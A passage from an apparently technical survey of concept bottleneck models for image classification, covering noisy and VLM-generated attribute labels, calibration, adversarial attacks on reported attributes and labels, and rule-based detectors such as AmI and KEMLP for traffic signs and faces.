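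Penaloza and colleagues change the loss. Their method samples a value for each attribute from the network's prediction and compares it with the dataset's label. If the two agree, the label causes no update. Let $p$ now be the probability that the network gives to the dataset's label. The new loss changes the attribute's raw score, on average, in proportion to $(1-p)^2$, instead of $1-p$ as with the usual loss.

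They report that this beat the usual loss on three datasets, with and without added noise. The formula explains only part of the gain. For a label with $p=0.9$, the update shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, but for one with $p=0.1$ it shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81. The update shrinks by the smallest proportion on labels that contradict the network's prediction, and in a good network many of those labels will be wrong.

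### Labels made by vision-language models

Vision-language models can replace human annotators, but their labels often differ from expert ones. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared the two kinds of labels on rendered shapes, celebrity faces and the CUB birds. CLIP scored how well a picture matched each attribute's description, and Grounding DINO searched the picture for the attribute. The researchers also asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images, whether each attribute was present. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the attributes.

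| Source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, asked directly | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

When LLaVA-Phi3 reported an attribute of a bird, it was usually right, but it missed many attributes that the experts had marked. All three models did worst on the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues suspect that these rendered scenes were too unlike the models' training images, since the models had almost certainly learned the colours and shapes. They chose LLaVA-Phi3 partly for its low cost and expected larger models to do better, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the much stronger models of 2026 perform.

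Tapli and colleagues found another sign that such models struggle with bird attributes. In their entropy check, the 100 highest attribute scores had an average entropy of 4.31 for the human-written CUB attributes, 4.49 for terms from Roman law and 4.55 for random strings. These values correspond to spreading the score evenly over about 74, 89 and 95 of the 100 attributes. The vision-language model separated real bird attributes from legal terms only slightly. This may be partly because many bird attributes resemble each other, such as a yellow belly and a yellow breast.

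Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks with the different labels and the same attribute lists. Each cell gives the F1 score for the class label, then a score for the attributes. The class label in the shapes task was whether the picture contained a red pill-shaped object, and in the faces task it was the person's gender.

| Attribute labels from | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
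| Experts | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free bottleneck) | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.43 |

On all three tasks, the label-free bottleneck came close to the expert-trained one at predicting the class label or beat it, but its attributes were far worse. The size of the attribute gap is uncertain. Debole and colleagues define the attribute score as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a picture with the attribute scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.25 would mean that pictures with the attribute tend to score lower than pictures without it. The numbers would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores about the same as the attribute's frequency. On either measure, the expert-trained models' attributes were much better.

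### Right labels from wrong attributes

A classifier can predict the correct class label even when its attribute scores don't match the attributes they are named after. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are men, a tenth of the men wear a necktie and none of the women do. A bottleneck trained to predict gender gives every man a "necktie" score of 1 and every woman a score of 0. Its label is always correct, but its necktie score is wrong for nine men in ten, or 45% of the photographs. Even if a detector's scores are always the opposite of the truth, a label rule trained on them can compensate with a negative weight.

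Moreau and colleagues' results on birds also show that a classifier can be better at predicting labels but worse at predicting attributes. With their larger network, f-CBM reached 85.3% label accuracy with an average attribute error of 0.273, while an independently trained bottleneck reached 72.3% with an error of 0.081.

These attribute errors are hard to interpret, however, because they measure disagreement with a fine-tuned CLIP model, whose values the team treated as correct. The team also gave the models a written description of each bird, generated from its attribute labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models detect attributes from a photograph alone.

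### Calibration

People often want to use a score of 0.8 as a probability. This works only if the score is calibrated, which means that 80% of the pictures with a score of 0.8 do have the attribute. To measure this, sort $n$ pictures into groups with similar scores. If group $b$ has $n_b$ pictures, an average score of $\bar s_b$ and a share $f_b$ that truly have the attribute, the expected calibration error is

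$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|f_b-\bar s_b\big|$$

For example, suppose a detector gives "red wing" a score of 0.9 on 100 pictures, 70 of which show a red wing, and a score of 0.2 on another 100, 20 of which do. The calibration error is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0=0.1$, all of it from the high scores.

A calibrated score can still be useless. If a fifth of all birds have a crest, a detector that returns 0.2 for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which birds have one. Calibration also depends on the labels used to check it. The network trained on labels with 40% noise gives 0.6 to an attribute that is certainly present, which is calibrated against the noisy labels but too low when checked against correct ones.

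Calibration matters when people have time to check only a few attributes. Park and colleagues recommend correcting the most uncertain scores first, meaning those closest to 0.5. This fails if the wrong scores are close to 0 or 1. Heidemann and colleagues edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their network still returned high scores for the bill's colour, length and shape, so anyone following the rule would check these attributes last. Two of the three scores stayed high even after they removed the whole head.

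### Attributes under changed conditions

A detector that relies on a substitute clue works only when the clue and the attribute occur together. A network that reports "octagonal" because of the word "STOP" could miss the shape of a Mexican stop sign, which is octagonal but reads "ALTO". Its scores could be badly wrong in Mexico even if they were well calibrated in Germany. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks likewise made about twice as many attribute errors when birds appeared on unfamiliar backgrounds.

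The design of the bottleneck may matter less than the data. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) added a different level of random noise to the attribute values for each of ten groups of bird species, so that the noise level became a misleading clue. Under this shift, the label accuracy of six bottleneck models ranged only from 69.6% to 71.9%. These figures don't measure whether the models predicted the attributes correctly.

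A person's corrections to attributes can also fail to fix the label in new conditions. Suppose a label rule adds twice an attribute's value to an unnamed number $u$ and chooses "cardinal" if the total is above zero. In training, $u$ stays between −1 and 1, so entering a 1 for the attribute always produces "cardinal". In fog, $u$ might fall to −3. The same correction then gives a total of $2-3=-1$, and the label remains wrong. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) calls this kind of problem "leakage poisoning".

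If a bottleneck's final classifier receives only named attributes, correcting all of them removes the photograph's influence on the prediction, so the fog can no longer affect it. If a person corrects only some attributes, the remaining scores can still contain errors caused by the fog.

### Checks before relying on an attribute

Someone who plans to rely on reported attributes can test them without knowing how the network works inside, apart from the last two checks:

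1. **Score each attribute separately.** Label a sample of pictures by what each one shows, not by its class, and calculate precision and recall. Compare the accuracy with that of always answering "absent".
2. **Separate attributes that occur together.** Compare accuracy on pictures with only one of two attributes with accuracy on pictures with both or neither. On birds, Heidemann and colleagues found the largest gaps for the most strongly correlated pairs.
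3. **Remove the attribute.** Edit it out and count how often a correct "present" changes to "absent". Then alter an unrelated region of the same size, which should change nothing.
4. **Check calibration where the network will work.** Use pictures from the same cameras, places and weather, since a good result on the original test set may not carry over.
5. **Find the pixels that matter.** A saliency map should have its highest point on the attribute. These maps are unreliable, so this is only supporting evidence.
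6. **Replace the attribute names.** For a bottleneck built on a vision-language model, retrain with random words as attributes. If label accuracy barely changes, the original names explain little about the label.

Heidemann and colleagues tried the second, third and fifth checks on a network whose training pictures usually showed the torus and the icosphere together. All three checks revealed that the network had learned the icosphere poorly, which accuracy on an ordinary test set had not shown.

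Testing is harder with real photographs. For traffic signs, only 18 of 903 attribute pairs had enough pictures for the second check. The results can also conflict. For the digits 1 and 2, accuracy on separate pictures suggested that the network had trouble with the 2. But editing out the 1 barely changed the score for "1", while editing out the 2 changed the scores for both digits.

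## Whether reporting attributes makes a classifier more or less robust

Attribute scores can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the picture. An attacker can also alter a picture to change the label, the attributes or both. Reporting attributes could make these attacks harder, because a bottleneck should ignore whatever its attributes don't describe, or easier, because the network has more outputs that can go wrong.

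### A filter or a larger target

Because a bottleneck computes its label from the attribute scores alone, an alteration $\delta$ that leaves the scores unchanged can't change the label:

$$g(x+\delta)=g(x)\;\Rightarrow\; f(g(x+\delta))=f(g(x))$$

A classifier that identifies birds only from a list of their attributes should be unaffected by a change of background, because the list has no entry for leaves or water. In Koh and colleagues' test on changed backgrounds, concept bottleneck models mislabelled fewer birds than an ordinary network did, which fits this argument.

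The same formula holds for any layer that the label depends on, in any network. A bottleneck filters out an attack only if attribute scores are harder to change than the internal features of an ordinary network. Tests by Raman and colleagues give reason to doubt that they are, since covering an unrelated part of a bird changed its attribute scores almost as much as covering the relevant part.

The opposing argument is that a network that reports 112 attributes has 113 outputs to protect, and an attacker can change some of them without changing the others. The earlier rule for three birds shows how this can happen. The scores in brackets are for a black body, a red wing and a crest, and the model reports an attribute when its score is above 0.5.

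| Picture | Attribute scores | Crow | Red-winged blackbird | Cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird, unaltered | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Blackbird, attacked | (0.4, 1, 0) | −1.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Crow, unaltered | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Crow, attacked | (1, 0.3, 0) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The attack on the blackbird removes "black body" from the report, but the label stays correct. The attack on the crow changes the label to "red-winged blackbird", but the model still reports a black body, no red wing and no crest. Rounding the attribute scores to 0 or 1 before applying the label rule would prevent the failure on the crow but not the one on the blackbird.

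### Attacks on the reported attributes

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for small pixel perturbations that change the attributes a model reports but not the label it predicts. Erasure attacks remove attributes that the model had reported, introduction attacks add false ones, and confounding attacks do both. In their example, a knee X-ray keeps its arthritis grade but gets a much higher score for bone spurs, which could lead a doctor to prescribe unnecessary drugs or surgery.

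They tested the attacks on the CUB birds, the knee X-rays and handwritten digits with 12 attributes, ten of which identify the digit. They drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped those that the model mislabelled or whose attributes it predicted badly. For the X-rays, whose attributes are continuous, they counted an erasure as successful if the attribute's value changed by more than 2. The "introduced" columns give the number of false attributes as a percentage of the number originally reported.

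| Training | Digits, erased | Birds, erased | X-rays, changed | Digits, introduced | Birds, introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 114% | 33% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 71% | 30% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 102% | 31% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% | 18% | 13% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% | 13% | 23% |

Without the defence, attempts to erase attributes succeeded about half the time or more in almost every case. Adding false attributes was harder with birds, where the attack added about one for every three the model had reported. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues ran a standard pixel attack that does not use the attribute scores. It erased only 1% of the bird attributes in one test, but in another the model kept only 77% of them, so this baseline is hard to interpret.

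They conclude that joint training makes attributes easier to attack than sequential training does, and suspect that it ties attributes to the label through spurious correlations. The erasure results support the conclusion on all three datasets, but on birds, introduction attacks worked about equally well against both kinds of model. The confounding attack on X-rays changed attributes by 0.57 on average after joint training and by 1.06 after sequential training, the reverse of what they expected.

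Opsahl and Antun instead changed the label while keeping every reported attribute the same. Their search follows a standard pixel attack but weakens or reverses pixel changes that are about to flip an attribute. It succeeded on 57.4% of bird pictures, compared with 16.2% for the standard attack. Their models had learned the bird attributes poorly, so the 57.4% figure may not apply to better models. The models learned the attributes well on drawings of shapes, where the search succeeded on 35.5% and 26.6% of pictures in two versions of the dataset. The standard attack came within about four points of both rates, so the special search did little to keep the attributes unchanged there.

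A test that checks only for wrong labels would miss every erasure and introduction in the table above. In the position paper *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose also searching for outputs that break logical rules about attributes. For example, if a rule stated that every stop sign is octagonal, a network that returned "stop sign" without "octagonal" would fail the test even if its label was right.

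### Adversarial training on attributes

The defence in the table, robust concept learning, is adversarial training in which the search for an altered image raises the attribute loss instead of the label loss. Each weight update then reduces a weighted sum of three losses: the label loss on the original image, the attribute loss on the original image, and the attribute loss on the altered image. The hybrid version trains only the attribute predictor for the first half of the epochs, then the whole network at a lower learning rate for the second half.

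Training this way cut successful erasures by more than half on every dataset. It worked best on X-rays, but on birds the attack still erased 23% of the attributes after hybrid training. Sinha and colleagues say that hybrid training outperforms joint training by a clear margin. This is true for erasure, but on birds hybrid training did worse against introduction (23%, compared with 13% for joint training).

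Training uses the altered images only in the attribute loss. This should still give the label some protection, because a bottleneck computes its label from the attributes. But it can't protect against small score changes like the one in the crow example, which flip the label without making any attribute look wrong.

### Label accuracy under attack

Sinha and colleagues held the label fixed, so their results don't show how easily an attacker can change it. *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) compared label accuracy under attack and found that bottlenecks, especially sequentially trained ones, were more robust than ordinary image networks. Adversarial training generally helped both designs, but by different amounts.

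A later study by Hanwei Zhang and others reported the advantage under weak to moderate attacks, which limits its value as a defence. A network without adversarial training typically drops to 0% accuracy under a strong pixel attack, as Hsiung and colleagues' ordinary networks did. A bottleneck that does better under weak attacks makes the attacker use a larger perturbation, but it may fail just as completely once the perturbation is large enough.

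These results are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues, because a bottleneck may make it harder for an attacker to change the label than an ordinary network does, yet still let the attacker corrupt the attributes it reports.

### Extra tasks on shared layers

The filter argument doesn't apply to a parallel attribute head, because the classifier doesn't compute its label from the attributes. A parallel head could still help by changing the features it shares with the classifier. Mao, Gupta and colleagues argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that training a network on several tasks makes it more robust in general.

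Their argument begins with an attacker who wants to increase the average loss over $M$ tasks. For a very small perturbation, the possible increase is proportional to the length of the average gradient. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel when averaged, so more tasks give a shorter average gradient. If every pair of task gradients has the same correlation $r$, their theorem makes the attacker's effect proportional to

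$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\,r}{M}}$$

With 112 unrelated tasks, the effect falls to about 9% of its value for one task. If the tasks have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 71%, and adding more tasks barely reduces it further. Attributes of the same bird are often strongly related, so they are probably closer to the correlated case.

The theorem also concerns an attack on every output at once. An attacker who only wants a wrong label can ignore the attribute losses, so no gradients cancel.

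Mao and colleagues therefore also tested attacks on a single task. They trained 110 networks on Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes, each with a main task such as estimating depth and one additional task such as finding edges. They attacked the main task with pixel changes of up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The additional task improved the main task's results under attack in 90 of the 110 cases, by 10% on average, and its results on unaltered images in 70 cases.

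The gains depended heavily on which tasks were paired. Adding edge detection reduced the error of one depth task under attack by 33%, but adding a shading task increased it by 17%. On street scenes, a 100-step attack cut a segmentation network's overlap score from 48.6 to 10.2, and extra tasks recovered about one point. Adding extra tasks to adversarial training raised the segmentation score under attack by up to 2.4 points.

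A larger replication found less benefit from extra tasks. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) trained 935 networks on combinations of 11 Taskonomy tasks. They confirmed that extra tasks improved robustness when they limited the overall length of the perturbation ($\ell_2$). When they limited the change to each pixel separately ($\ell_\infty$), as Mao and colleagues had done, extra tasks did not reliably help once pixels could change by more than 4. With larger encoders, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multitask networks were more vulnerable than single-task ones to an attack on one task.

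The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, since the 90 successes came from attacks with a limit of 4. They also measure robustness differently. Ghamizi and colleagues' main measure is the increase in error divided by the error on unaltered images, which can make a network look less robust because it is more accurate on those images. If an attack raises one network's error from 0.10 to 0.50 and another's from 0.08 to 0.45, the second network has the lower error both before and after the attack, but its relative increase is larger, at 4.6 compared with 4.0.

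Ghamizi and colleagues also tried giving less weight to the more vulnerable tasks. This greatly improved results against a standard attack, but two stronger attacks, one of which adjusts itself to the task weights, removed the benefit. The reweighting had apparently made the network's gradients less useful to the standard attack without making the network more robust. Choosing the tasks carefully worked better than reweighting them. Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GAT*, later built auxiliary tasks into adversarial training for cases with limited training data. (The method shares its abbreviation with that of Hsiung and colleagues but is otherwise unrelated.)

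*Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that attacks on one task transferred more to the others as the tasks shared more of the network. On one set of indoor scenes, transfer increased 23-fold for attacks on segmentation and about 2-fold for attacks on depth. In a network with a parallel attribute head, an attack on the label might therefore damage the attributes too.

Most of the extra tasks in these experiments required the network to output a value for every pixel, such as its depth. It is an open question whether a list of bird attributes would have the same effect.

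### Random changes to generated pictures

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why studies of bottlenecks disagree. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a post-hoc bottleneck built on the same network, using pictures from a generator with its own attribute layer. The generator turns a latent code into internal features, the features into attributes, and the attributes back into features, from which it draws the picture. Each attribute has one number for its presence and one for its absence.

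This allows two kinds of change. A latent change adds a small vector to the latent code and alters the picture continuously. An attribute flip swaps an attribute's two numbers, for example to make a white belly non-white. Zhang and colleagues call the two kinds "geometric" and "semantic", but latent changes alter attributes too. On birds, the largest latent change flipped four of the 15 attributes on average.

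They kept only generated pictures that both networks labelled the same way, and treated that label as correct. The table shows how often each network then changed its label for pictures of birds.

| Change | Attributes flipped, average | Ordinary network | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, length 0.05 | 0.4 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent, length 0.1 | 0.8 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Latent, length 0.3 | 2.1 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
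| Latent, length 0.5 | 3.2 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Latent, length 0.8 | 4.1 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| One attribute | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Two attributes | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| Five attributes | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten attributes | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck changed its label more often in all nine tests. With nine tests, some small differences can look significant by chance, so Zhang and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. After the correction, only the difference for five flipped attributes was significant ($p=0.032$). The others had corrected p-values between 0.073 and 0.098.

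The other eight differences may still be real. The p-values come from five overlapping samples of 200 pictures each, so they depend partly on how many samples the team drew. The sizes of the differences are more informative. The bottleneck was less stable by 0.4 to 4.4 points, which matters little when both networks change their label for most of the pictures.

A changed label may also be correct, because with 200 species to choose from, a bird with a different belly colour may look like another species. Nobody checked what the altered pictures showed, so the test measures how sensitive the networks are but doesn't distinguish correct label changes from mistakes.

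The second dataset, RIVAL-10, has photographs from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, labelled for 18 attributes. Flipping even ten attributes in generated pictures of these classes changed the networks' labels for only about 6% of pictures, with no clear difference between the two networks.

### Guarantees from random flips

Random changes can miss the worst case. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of an input and can guarantee that no small change will alter the result. For latent changes, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the code. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no latent change shorter than

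$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, this certified radius is about 0.13.

For attributes, each copy has every attribute flipped independently with probability $\rho$. Suppose $\rho=0.1$, one label gets 95% of the votes, and an attacker flips the attribute "white belly". Before the attack, that attribute keeps its original value in 90% of the copies. In the worst case, the label wins all of those copies and only half of the other 10%. The attacker's flip reverses the two shares, so the label still wins at least $0.1+0.5\times0.9=0.55$ of the votes. In general, a label with a share $p\ge1-\rho$ is safe from one flip if

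$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\big(p-(1-\rho)\big)>\frac12$$

For $\rho=0.1$, this requires more than 94.4% of the votes. Few bird labels can reach that, because flipping one attribute changed the label for over 40% of pictures. The average certified radius on birds was at most 0.009 flips for either network, so fewer than one picture in a hundred had any guarantee. On RIVAL-10, the radius at $\rho=0.1$ was about 1.8 flips for both networks.

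With latent smoothing, the ordinary network did slightly better than the bottleneck on birds. At $\sigma=0.1$, its vote matched the original label for 81.7% of pictures, compared with 77.2% for the bottleneck, and its average radius was 0.103, compared with 0.092.

### Worst-case search through the generator

The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used gradients to search for the most damaging alteration. Their attack backpropagated the loss through the classifier and the generator to either the latent code or the generator's attribute layer. The table gives accuracy on generated birds.

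| Target and strength of attack | Ordinary | Bottleneck | Ordinary, smoothed | Bottleneck, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Latent code, 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Attribute layer, 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Attribute layer, 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The bottleneck resisted latent attacks better but attacks on the attribute layer worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out some variation but also gives the attacker another place to attack. Every accuracy is a multiple of half a percent, so the test set probably had 200 pictures. At that size, the three-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the 15.5-point difference under the stronger latent attack could not.

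Changes to the attributes in the picture may affect the bottleneck more simply because it computes its label from attributes. This fits the experiment better than the explanation that its attribute scores give an attacker a new point of entry. The attacker changed the generator's attributes, which affect the picture whichever network classifies it, and never touched the bottleneck's scores. Some of this sensitivity may be desirable, since a changed label isn't always a mistake.

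It is also odd that the bottleneck did better under the latent attack but worse in the latent certificates and random tests. Attack strength and certified radius are probably not on the same scale. At the lowest noise level, the ordinary network's average certified radius was 0.023, yet with smoothing it was only 33.5% accurate under an attack of strength 0.01. This would make sense if the attack limits the change to each number in the latent code separately, while the certificate limits the length of the whole change. Alternatively, the bottleneck's gradients may be less useful to the attacker, as with the reweighted tasks of Ghamizi and colleagues. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help to tell whether the bottleneck is really more robust.

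### Similar classes and longer attribute lists

To find out why the results for birds and RIVAL-10 differed so much, Zhang and colleagues added classes to RIVAL-10 that were either similar to the original ten or unlike them. Adding similar classes made both networks much less stable. Latent changes altered the label for less than 1% of pictures when the ten added classes were dissimilar, and for up to about 10% when they were similar.

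With similar classes, the ResNet-50 bottleneck was more stable than the ordinary network. At one strength of latent change, for example, it changed 7.4% of its labels, while the ordinary network changed 9.9%. Its certified radius for attribute flips at $\rho=0.1$ was also larger, at 0.91 compared with 0.83. With dissimilar classes, its radius was smaller than the ordinary network's, at 0.90 compared with 0.96. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful for telling similar classes apart.

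Their other results don't support this advice. When they repeated the test with DenseNet-161, another standard image network, the bottleneck was less stable with similar classes. Latent changes of length 0.5 changed 12.2% of its labels, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary network, and ten attribute flips changed 22.2%, compared with 14.1%. The ordinary network was also slightly more stable on the 200 bird species, which are very similar to each other. Similarity between classes clearly makes labels less stable, but it doesn't predict which design will be more stable.

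They also lengthened the RIVAL-10 attribute list from 18 entries to 27 and then 36. After ten flips, the bottleneck changed 5.7%, 9.3% and 3.1% of its labels, respectively. The ordinary network, which has no attribute list, changed 5.8%, 9.4% and 2.7%. Since the two networks' rates rose and fell together, most of the effect must come from the generator, whose attribute layer also grew.

### How far the results fit together

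Sinha and colleagues found bottlenecks fragile, while Rasheed and colleagues found them robust. Zhang and colleagues present their results as an explanation for this disagreement, and they are right that robustness depends on which output the test measures and what the attacker may change. The choice of output is enough to explain the disagreement, because Sinha and colleagues measured attributes and Rasheed and colleagues measured labels.

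The new experiments don't test that explanation directly, because they differ from the earlier ones in almost every respect. They use generated pictures and post-hoc bottlenecks on a fixed network, while the earlier studies altered pixels and trained the attribute predictor for the task. None of the new attacks was designed to change the reported attributes while keeping the label, which was the failure Sinha and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for real photographs or for bottlenecks trained end to end, and that they are not a substitute for testing with pixel attacks.

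The comparison is also limited because it includes only pictures on which both networks agreed. This makes it fair at the start, since both networks begin at 100%, but it removes the pictures on which their designs lead to different answers, so any difference in robustness on those pictures would not show up.

A direct test would train an ordinary network, one with a parallel attribute head and one with an attribute bottleneck on the same photographs, with and without adversarial training. It would then run new attacks on each network's label and on any attributes it reports. Without such a test, the evidence gives no good reason to add attributes as a defence for the label, though it does show that the attributes themselves need defending.

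### Features that nobody labelled

Attribute-like features can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's internal features into a long list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one input. People name each number after the inputs that make it large. In a 2026 study, Aaron Li and colleagues evaluated how well these features withstand adversarial inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that highly interpretable features can still be fragile.

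A sparse autoencoder used only to inspect a model resembles a parallel head, because the model's output doesn't pass through it. An altered input could therefore change the named features without changing the output, and someone who checked only the output would not notice.

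## Using reported attributes to catch wrong labels

Even if reporting attributes doesn't protect a label, it may reveal that the label is wrong. Suppose a network labels a sign "speed limit" but reports that it is octagonal. Speed limit signs in Germany are round, so at least one output must be wrong. A car could then slow down or wait for the next camera image instead of acting on the label. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia had this kind of use in mind for richer outputs.

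### A rule for stop signs

Because only stop signs are octagonal in Germany, the rule works in both directions:

$$\text{label is "stop"}\iff\text{the sign is octagonal}$$

The colour red is less useful here because German speed limit signs have a red border. The rule also misses many errors. If the network classifies a 30 sign as an 80 sign, neither label is "stop" and the sign is not octagonal, so the label does not conflict with the reported shape. Catching that error would require an attribute that differs between the two signs, such as the first digit.

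A check also works only if the label and the attributes can disagree. A concept bottleneck that rounds its attribute scores computes the label from the same values it reports, so the two will usually agree even when both are wrong. If the scores aren't rounded, a check can catch some errors, such as the one in the earlier attack on the picture of a crow, where the label changed to "red-winged blackbird" while the model still reported no red wing.

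### Detection and false alarms

Suppose a separate detector misses 5% of octagons and wrongly reports one on 2% of other signs. An attacker alters a stop sign so that the network labels it "speed limit". If the alteration doesn't affect the detector, it still finds the octagon 95% of the time, so the check flags that share of these wrong labels.

The check also raises false alarms on unaltered signs with correct labels. If one sign in 20 is a stop sign, the false alarm rate is

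$$0.05\times0.05+0.95\times0.02=0.0215$$

This is only about 2%, but attacks may be much rarer. If an attacker has altered one sign in 1,000, 100,000 signs produce 95 correct alarms and about 2,150 false ones, so only about one alarm in 24 is correct.

Now suppose a share $q$ of the alterations that change the label also hide the octagon from the detector. The check then flags $0.95(1-q)$ of the wrong labels, which is 19% for $q=0.8$ and zero for $q=1$. The false alarm rate stays the same, so once $q$ exceeds about 0.98, the check flags wrong labels less often than correct ones.

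A single change to the input can make both the label and the reported attribute wrong, even if the attacker didn't plan to fool both. If a network reports "octagonal" because it detects the word "STOP", a sticker over the word may change both. This is more likely when the two outputs share layers.

A semantic change can also make the rule false. If someone paints a stop sign blue, a rule that stop signs are red would flag the label even though it is correct, because the sign is unusual.

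### A detector for altered faces

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes AmI, a detector that works with VGG-Face, a network that names the person in a photograph. VGG-Face doesn't report attributes, so AmI instead looks for neurons that respond to the eyes, nose and mouth.

To find the neurons for the nose, AmI pastes other people's noses onto a face and records which neurons change most. It then pastes the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change least. AmI keeps the neurons that pass both tests, fewer than 20 per layer for each attribute. It then makes a second version of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the others. If the two versions identify different people, AmI flags the photograph.

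Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected an average of 94% of altered photographs across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.9% of unaltered ones. An earlier detector, which simplifies the colours and smooths the picture, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%. When the researchers left out the neurons for one attribute, AmI still detected most attacks, but it wrongly flagged between 18% and 27% of unaltered photographs. Although they concluded that AmI was robust to the choice of neurons, the choice greatly affects how often it flags unaltered photographs.

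*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. AmI detected none of Carlini's final altered photographs, even though he limited pixel changes to a third of the usual size. He ignored the detector when he computed the images, and expected that an attack designed to evade it would be much more efficient. He needed a median of 25 attempts per successful image, so AmI did stop most single attempts, but that is little protection against someone who can first test images on a copy of the detector. The result covers attacks that accept any wrong name, not attempts to impersonate a chosen person.

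Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran AmI with its published settings on four of the attacks and detected 19% to 66% of the altered photographs, while the original paper reported 85% to 98%. They could reproduce the original figures only by tuning one setting, the amount by which AmI strengthens the chosen neurons, separately for each kind of attack, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack to tune for.

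Ma and Ye also found a value of this setting that detects attacks like Carlini's, and they describe the result as a 100% detection rate. By their own counts, VGG-Face still correctly labelled 5,385 of the 6,705 images made with the attack code. AmI flagged every image that VGG-Face labelled wrongly, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the correctly labelled ones.

AmI compares two versions of the same network, so its failure isn't direct evidence against comparing a label with reported attributes. It does show that a detection rate can be misleading when it is reported without the false alarm rate at the same setting, or measured without an attacker who keeps trying.

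### Separate detectors joined by rules

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combined a traffic sign classifier with separate detectors for properties such as shape and content. Their system, KEMLP, uses the rules both to detect a conflict and to correct the label.

It has two kinds of rule. A permissive rule states that an attribute is enough to establish the label, as when the word "STOP" implies a stop sign. A preventive rule states that the label requires an attribute, as when a stop sign must be octagonal. Each rule has a weight, and so does the main network's answer. For each possible label $o$, KEMLP adds up the weights of everything that is consistent with it:

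$$P(o)\propto\exp\Big(b_o+w_*[o=s_*]+\sum_i w_i[s_i\Rightarrow o]+\sum_j w_j[o\Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

Here $s_*$ is the main network's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the detectors' answers, and $b_o$ adjusts for how common each label is. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

For example, suppose the main network has a weight of 2, the word rule and the octagon rule each have a weight of 3, and $b_o$ is zero.

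| Case | Network's label | Word found | Octagon found | Score for "stop" | Score for "not stop" | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, only the network fooled | Not stop | Yes | Yes | 6 | 5 | 73% |
| Stop sign, word detector also fooled | Not stop | No | Yes | 6 | 8 | 12% |
| Speed limit sign, only the network fooled | Stop | No | No | 5 | 6 | 27% |

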